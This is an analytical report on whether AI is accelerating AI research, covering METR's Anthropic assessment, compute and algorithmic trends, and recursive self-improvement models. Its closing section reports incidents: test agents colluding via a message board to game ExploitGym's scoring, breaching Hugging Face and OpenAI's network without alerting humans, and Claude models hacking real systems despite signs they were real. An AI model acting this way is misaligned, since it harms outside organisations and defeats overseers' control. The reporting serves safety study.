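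More staff and more money may also explain the acceleration. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mention hiring, according to dprkay, and one of them considers it the biggest factor. Another says only that they favour a "redacted non-AI factor". Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding doesn't contradict METR's on training compute, because research also takes staff, data and computing power for experiments. But the two findings are hard to reconcile with a figure as high as 80%, unless spending on AI agents is a large share of the inputs that grew.

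The evidence that the pace has quickened is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. A ratio between 1.3 and 2 would fit most versions of the data, and AI has very probably contributed to the increase. Only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence needed to judge whether AI accounts for most of it.

### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic's risk reports include a section on automated research. In May 2026, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the subject. The report relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, its questions were coarse, and its framing could affect the answers. Another reason was that METR's earlier research had shown that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also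 said the argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the August report that AI made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. This is consistent with METR's doubling, because Anthropic compared its work with the same work done without AI, while METR compared the present with the past. METR's central guesses also imply a speedup from AI of less than two, at about 1.7 times. However, METR read both the public report and a private version, and concluded in a separate review that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

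Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, went further and concluded from reading it that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for when greater risk calls for stronger safeguards. Her conclusion matters for what Anthropic has committed to do, but it isn't based on any new measurement.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap" for speeding up too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks,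 including where the company stands relative to the policy. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible from a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

McCandlish's argument is somewhat persuasive, since a secret that speeds up one laboratory would presumably speed up others. But withholding evidence also means that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report appeared, and a finding that the pace of its research had doubled could appeal to investors. METR's independence is some protection against this conflict of interest, but Anthropic decided which supporting evidence anyone else could read.

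### Agents on real research tasks

OpenAI measured something more direct, how often agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. Its September report on research acceleration gave monthly success rates by task length from January to July 2026. In November OpenAI extended the series and revised its method. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%. The rate was far higher for monitoring training runs than for writing the code that serves models to users.

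These are real jobs, so they include the vague requests and broken tools that benchmark designers try to remove. But they aren't a fixed test, because researchers choose which jobs to hand over. Researchers probably try harder jobs as they come to trust the agents, which would lower the success rate, and they may also learn to write clearer instructions, which would raise it.

On METR's success curve, with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a rise from 23% to 46% at the same task length corresponds to about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon. Over seven months, that is roughly one doubling every four months, which is close to the trend on METR's benchmark tasks. A shallower slope, like Opus 4.5's, would give a doubling time of under three months. OpenAI's tasks may not follow either curve, but the increase is large enough to show that the rapid progress isn't confined to benchmarks.

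Agents perform much worse in these internal measurements than on the benchmarks. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, whereas the best models have a horizon of about a working week on METR's November tasks. Although its agents improved, OpenAI found only a small rise in the pace at which its models get better, so doubling the success rate on tasks of a few hours evidently doesn't double the speed of the research they belong to.

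Google published a similar chart in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document that accompanied the model's release. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend. Naam's 80% horizon of nine minutes for Google comes from this chart.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. By Anthropic's count, that share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends partly on how those models classify work as led by Claude. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead research by mid-2027 and that research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The index alone is weak evidence for such dates, because the projection depends heavily on the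 curve fitted to its two values. A straight line reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve (taking February as 1%) passes 90% in February 2027. Neither accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is harder than the work Claude took over first.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies a modest speedup. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, so the pace would rise by a factor of 1.35. This is consistent with METR's interviews, in which staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

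### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam uses the company data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He compares his 80% horizons for OpenAI and Google with a prediction that uses scores on Epoch's index to extend METR's older results to current models. The prediction is roughly nine hours for OpenAI, where he finds 16 minutes, and roughly six hours for Google, where he finds nine minutes, making it 33 and 41 times too long. The original *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

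The people Naam criticises had expected part of this gap. As he acknowledges, *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark times and real ones could differ a great deal, and its authors have since revised their forecasts. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own work, and experts can be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR timed, so a task that METR would call an hour long might count as six minutes at OpenAI. A tenfold difference in speed would still leave a gap of three or four times.

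The 80% success rate may account for much of the rest. Suppose that 15% of requests are too vague, or depend on tools too faulty, for an agent to complete at any length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the others. With a slope of 0.6, that cuts the measured 80% horizon to a fifth, even though the agent is no less capable. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for impossible requests, but at an 80% success rate, a small error in the estimated number of them changes the corrected figure a lot.

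His claim that the gap is widening is more important, because otherwise steady growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied. The rise from 23% to 46% on longer tasks seems to conflict with this. Both can be true if agents improved mainly on long tasks and gained little reliability on short ones, as happened with Opus 4.5 on METR's tests. Four months is also a short time, and the staff's choice of tasks may have changed.

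Naam's figures are a better guide than METR's trend to what can safely go unchecked in a research laboratory today. They don't refute the trend, which describes a different set of tasks and is usually quoted at a 50% success rate. AI could still speed up research, because a researcher who checks every result can gain a good deal from an agent that fails half the time, if checking takes much less time than doing the work.

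### Why productivity, code and progress give different answers

Measures of AI's effect on the same kind of work range from 1.4 to 12 times, largely because they count different things.

| Measure | Change | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | About 12 times | People's impression of their own productivity |
| Code merged at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 rate | Lines of code per day |
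| METR survey, speed | 3 times | People's estimate of how much faster they work |
| METR survey, value | 1.4 to 2 times | People's estimate of how much more their work is worth |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier slope | Scores, mostly on checkable tasks |

The polls are the weakest evidence. Staff answered them quickly in Slack, and METR gave them very little weight. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the most natural reading of that claim is that Anthropic would be indifferent between having the AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without any AI. The post calls this very unlikely. By October the claimed factor had tripled, to 12. If gains that large translated directly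 into faster research, the AECI line should have become far steeper during 2026, but even the faster recent pace that dprkay suspects is only about twice the old one.

People also seem to distinguish speed from value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI tools made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value may rise less than speed if people spend the time they save on less useful work. Respondents estimated that AI tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR found the answers broadly consistent with one another but gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were so large.

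Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that the eightfold increase in lines of code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of the average researcher at Anthropic. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did.

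A simplified version shows what is at stake. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. One common economic assumption is that code and other work can partly replace each other, with

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding had taken a third of the time instead of half, the exponent for code would be one third and output would double. If instead every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would save only half the time, so research could at most double. The amount of code could also at most double, because researchers would have no use for more.

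The amount of code rose eightfold, so Kwa has good grounds for rejecting fixed proportions, unless much of the extra code is worth less. Replies to Kwa's post give reasons it might be. One describes a company that now tests many more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. The extra tests are worth running because they now take little effort, but each one adds less value than the average test did before agents arrived. Agents may also write longer programs for the same job.

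Higher output from each researcher still doesn't raise the company's pace by the same amount, because experiments have to wait for computing power and a training run takes weeks however quickly someone wrote the code for it. Agents also cost money, and dprkay reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the heaviest-spending tenth of its researchers were each using at least $7,500 worth of model output a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks it can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable. A poll records how useful a model feels this week, but the benefit to the next model appears months later, after researchers have learned to work with the tool and finished training that model with it.

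The index can also miss gains in research, because it mostly measures tasks with checkable answers. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts Anthropic's Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or roughly a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Zvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and gave it fewer general skills. METR lists the bias towards checkable tasks as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. However, METR also mentions signs that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world impact, which could happen when a model is specialised for research, as Model 2 may be.

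## What drives the growth: compute, algorithms and models of self-acceleration

Whether the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic can last depends on what goes into each new model and how much of that AI can supply. Developers improve models mainly by using more computing power (compute) and by finding better algorithms and data, which get more out of each unit of compute. More compute takes money, chips and electricity. AI itself might speed up the other part, the research that produces better algorithms.

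### Computing power and what it costs

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That figure and most of the others below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The last row comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis of training runs.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
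| Cost of training | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Length of training runs, since 2020 | 1.4 times | 2.1 years |

Training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, mostly because spending rises 3.5-fold a year. Each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before.

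Training runs are growing faster than the supply of chips. Companies can sustain this for a while by giving each run a larger share of their chips or letting it run longer, but both have limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments took the rest. If training grows fivefold a year and chip supply 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 80% in 2027. Runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). By this rough arithmetic, growth in training compute should soon slow towards the growth rate of chip supply, unless companies speed up their chip purchases.

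### Power, chips, money and data

Electricity limits growth partly because building takes time. The largest data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build, so companies have to start now on sites they want to use in late 2028. According to Epoch AI, the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should have that of 3.7 million by January 2028. The computing power of the largest site would then be growing about 2.2-fold a year, much slower than fivefold. Local opposition could slow growth further. Cunningham and colleagues report that it stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

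AI processors also need fast memory chips, so a memory shortage would slow the growth in processor sales. That growth fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. But 2023 was unusual because companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the slowdown alone is not evidence of a shortage.

Training costs are easier to project. If a training run costs an illustrative $1 billion today and costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost about $12 billion in two years, $43 billion in three and $150 billion in four. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, so costs are not growing much faster than income. But neither can triple every year for long before it becomes large relative to the whole economy, and only a few companies could afford a $150 billion run.

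There is no comparable date for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study arguing that better algorithms mostly make data go further, in which case data need not run out. They also cite an essay arguing that most supposed algorithmic progress is really better data. If the essay is right, some gains, such as those from filtering pre-training text, can happen only once. Others can continue as long as companies keep making new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which AI could help them do.

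Epoch AI thinks the trends in training compute, cost and data-centre size can continue through 2030. The mismatch between training runs and chip supply makes growth seem more likely to slow than Epoch AI suggests, though not necessarily to stop.

### Scaling laws and what a slowdown would cost

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's errors to the compute used to train it. In its simplest form,

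*L* = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*).

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text and *C* is training compute. *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from experiments. More compute shrinks only the second term, and does so slowly when *b* is small.

If *b* = 0.05, for example, a developer needs 0.9^(−1/0.05), or about 8.2, times as much compute to cut the removable error by 10%. Each further 10% cut requires another 8.2-fold increase, so two cuts require about 68 times the original compute. Halving the removable error would take 2^20, or about a million, times the original compute.

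The same pattern appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Steady growth in the index therefore requires exponential growth in the inputs to the models. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold and nothing else changed, the index would rise 4.5 points a year more slowly (6.5 × ln 2), or 9.5 points a year instead of the recent 14.

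This slope also gives an estimate of the contribution of better algorithms. A rise of 14 points a year implies that "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows by a factor of e^(14/6.5), or 8.6, each year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms supply the remaining factor of 1.7, but if training compute has hardly grown lately, they supply nearly all of the 8.6. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because companies have published little since 2024 about the compute behind their models. The slope comes from comparing different models, so it may already include some of the benefit of better algorithms.

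### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs, a year later, to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls to a third, algorithms have become three times as efficient. Ho, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, summarises a study whose central estimate was about threefold a year, and adds that better algorithms contributed less than extra compute over the decade it covers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a similar guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16 to 60. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.)

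Part of the difference comes from what each study covers. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, in models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's estimate uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, which by then was producing many of the gains. MIRI also measures catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. Unlike the first developer, they can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. Catch-up rates are useful for judging how soon a dangerous capability will spread, but they are a poor guide to how fast the frontier moves, since a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy.

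The data are also thin. MIRI fitted a separate trend line for each level of capability, and the compute needed fell about 2-fold a year at one level and 30,000-fold at another. The 60 is a weighted average of these rates and the 16 is their median. A critic commenting on the LessWrong version of the analysis, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The critic withdrew that point because leaving both out changed the 60 to 44 and left the median at 16. Later models may still look more efficient than they are because developers tuned them to benchmarks. The method can also go badly wrong when it compares only two models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold gain over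 a year.

The benefit of an algorithm can depend on the scale of training, which is the most important problem for theories of self-acceleration. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual innovations from 2012 to 2023. Others had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over that period, but the small-scale tests could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from designs whose advantage increases with compute. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

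So an invention from 2017 can keep producing "algorithmic progress" for years as training runs get bigger, without any new ideas. If compute stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too. The finding depends on a long extrapolation, from experiments of at most 10^18 operations to frontier training at around 10^23. In a later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that progress at fixed data and model size is only about 1.6-fold a year.

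Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold, counting post-training and better data. It notes that this rate would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Better data may explain some of the gain.

Training efficiency is also different from the efficiency of running a finished model, which determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate, based on the prices of openly available models, that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test falls 3.2-fold a year (range 1.5 to 6.8). Chip performance per dollar also rises 1.49-fold a year, so the total cost of reaching that score would fall nearly fivefold a year.

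### The growth model behind recursive self-improvement

Economists have adapted a standard model of research to the idea that AI could speed up its own development. It gives the growth rate of AI technology, *A*, as

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*),

where *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is how strongly the growth rate responds to extra effort. It is usually below 1, because two teams working at once often duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same research effort, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^*β*.

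Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling *A* lets those chips do twice as much research. *R* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Growth speeds up as technology improves if *λ* is greater than *β*, and slows down if *λ* is smaller, even though AI keeps getting better at research.

The table shows how many months each doubling of *A* takes if the first takes a year.

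| Doubling of *A* | *λ* = 0.8, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = *β* | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| Total for all five | 41 | 60 | 95 |

In the left-hand case, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 64 months in total, so the formula gives infinite technology by that point. No real process does that, so the sensible reading is that growth would accelerate until something outside the formula stopped it. In the right-hand case, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, a possibility that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out.

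Researchers can estimate the ratio *λ*/*β* from historical data, though they can't observe either parameter directly. When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort, with both rates measured in logarithms. A ratio above 1 means self-acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists earlier estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. Most of these estimates have ranges that include 1.

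This ratio depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. If research effort triples each year, algorithmic progress of 1.6-fold a year gives a ratio of 0.4, threefold gives exactly 1, and 10-fold gives 2.1. The same history can therefore support a forecast of either explosive growth or a slowdown, depending on which estimate is used.

### The part of the work that doesn't speed up

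The model assumed that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest no faster. The research then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the speedup to five times.

Limited compute for experiments could restrict how much AI researchers speed up progress. Testing an idea for better training requires training models, and many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. If every idea needs a large test and the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

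In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well research labour can replace compute, using 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure was the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and above 1 if one can readily replace the other. Their first model gave 2.58, which would imply that extra researchers could make up for scarce compute. Their second model, which uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run instead of its raw compute, gave about zero.

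The results are opposite because compute became much cheaper, while frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies responded to cheaper compute by buying far more of it for each researcher, which looks like substitution. But the cost of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The data aren't enough to tell which model is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, which in the second model fixes the number of affordable experiments in advance.

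The usual reply to the bottleneck objection is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Suppose a company can run ten large experiments a month and one succeeds. If AI systems chose and designed the experiments well enough for three to succeed, progress would triple on the same chips. This is a good reply, but the gain in this example can't exceed tenfold, because at most ten experiments can succeed. The gain also depends on judging which ideas are worth testing, the ability for which the evidence in current models is weakest. To exceed the tenfold limit, AI would have to learn more from small experiments, which would be difficult for algorithms whose benefits appear only at large scale.

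Epoch AI adds that training compute may be a bottleneck. If most past gains came from a few designs that improve with scale, then models of self-acceleration treat progress that came from bigger training runs as the work of researchers. Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI piece, thinks AI would definitely speed up progress but gives only about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

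AI may also speed up some kinds of research and then run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. Progress jumps when the robot arrives, then slows once the low apples are gone. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements in the NanoGPT contest made training 33 times faster, or about 4% each on average. The agents METR tested started near the end of that series, which may be one reason they gained so little.

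### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the feedback, in September 2026. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration, without more staff or chips, if

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

The first term, the ratio *λ*/*β*, equals 1 on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs are both tripling each year. The third term is 6.5, assuming that better algorithms raise the index as much as an equal increase in compute. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point better on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

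To test this, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI had no clear benefit for engineers at the start of that period, and for the end they used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

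Changing one uncertain number can reverse this result. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year instead of threefold, the first term becomes 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. If the 12-fold gain from Anthropic's October polls replaces the fourfold one, the estimate rises to the threshold. But the models behind those polls were probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the estimate again. Acceleration is less likely if research inputs are growing faster than threefold, because each unit of input is then producing less progress than the calculation assumes. One sign that they may be is OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

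Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper, are similarly cautious. They call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips and data to train still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the research loop, because data centres take time to build. But it is already operating, and it can speed up progress even if AI never becomes a good researcher.

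If self-sustaining acceleration comes soon, they think it is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, and at other work that a program can check, while improving more slowly at other work. Research could then accelerate well before the wider economy changed much.

### The newest estimate

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (27 October 2026) says self-acceleration requires two things: AI has to get more research done per chip, and the share of research that only people can do has to shrink. The earlier example shows why neither is enough alone. If the human share falls from 20% to 8% and then to about 3%, while AI stays ten times faster at everything else, the overall speedup rises from 3.6 to 5.8 and then 7.8, but it can't exceed ten unless AI also gets faster.

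For each condition, the study calculates a ratio that must exceed 1.

| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More research per chip | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Smaller human share | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The second ratio is based on METR's time horizons. The study uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research that people still do. This assumes that METR's tasks are a fair sample of research and that research is hard for AI because of its length. Both assumptions are doubtful for tasks that require judgement, so the ratio of 3.45 is probably too optimistic.

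The 49% is the share of 200,000 simulations in which both conditions held, with inputs drawn from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and not the probability that an explosion will happen. It does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because they ask whether the help AI gives now is enough, while the simulations model where the process leads as AI takes over more of the work.

This model leaves out compute for experiments, perhaps the most serious bottleneck, and including it would make an explosion less likely. The model also can't represent AI that chooses research directions far better than any person. Such AI is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, and including it would make an explosion more likely.

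In the model, how quickly AI becomes more efficient matters more than everything else combined. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth where efficiency improved fastest. AI companies could narrow that range by publishing how much compute their models need each year to do the same work.

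## Incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions

Faster research would produce more capable agents, but capability doesn't determine how an agent tends to behave unsupervised. Some of the best evidence about that behaviour comes from accidents. Between April and July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real organisations in ways nobody had requested. The largest case was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

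### The attack on Hugging Face

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their report draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

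In the second week of July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Under the instructions, no other method would count. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

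Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the intended flaw is useless in 30% to 40% of them. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in the process discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal system.

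Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that check. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents tried experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the rest. The agents developed conventions for pausing and vetoing work, and some signed their messages so others could verify the sender. They also duplicated work, ignored one another's requests and made confident predictions that were wrong.

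OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to fool. OpenAI wrote that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 11 July agents gained access to the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

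The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. But a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report reached a similar conclusion about motives, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

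OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked out the internal system they were using. Security staff, who did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant, erased them when they rebuilt the system. New agents had another board running soon after testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

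Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. A large share of the runs had already ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Meanwhile, agents kept working their way into OpenAI's own research network. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests, and it connected them to the Hugging Face breach the next day. OpenAI later found that its system for monitoring chains of thought would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but the system had not been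 running on these tests.

### Three smaller cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

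The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs, but continued. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The malicious software it published ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of improvement because that model was the newest of the three, but acknowledges that the cases aren't a controlled comparison.

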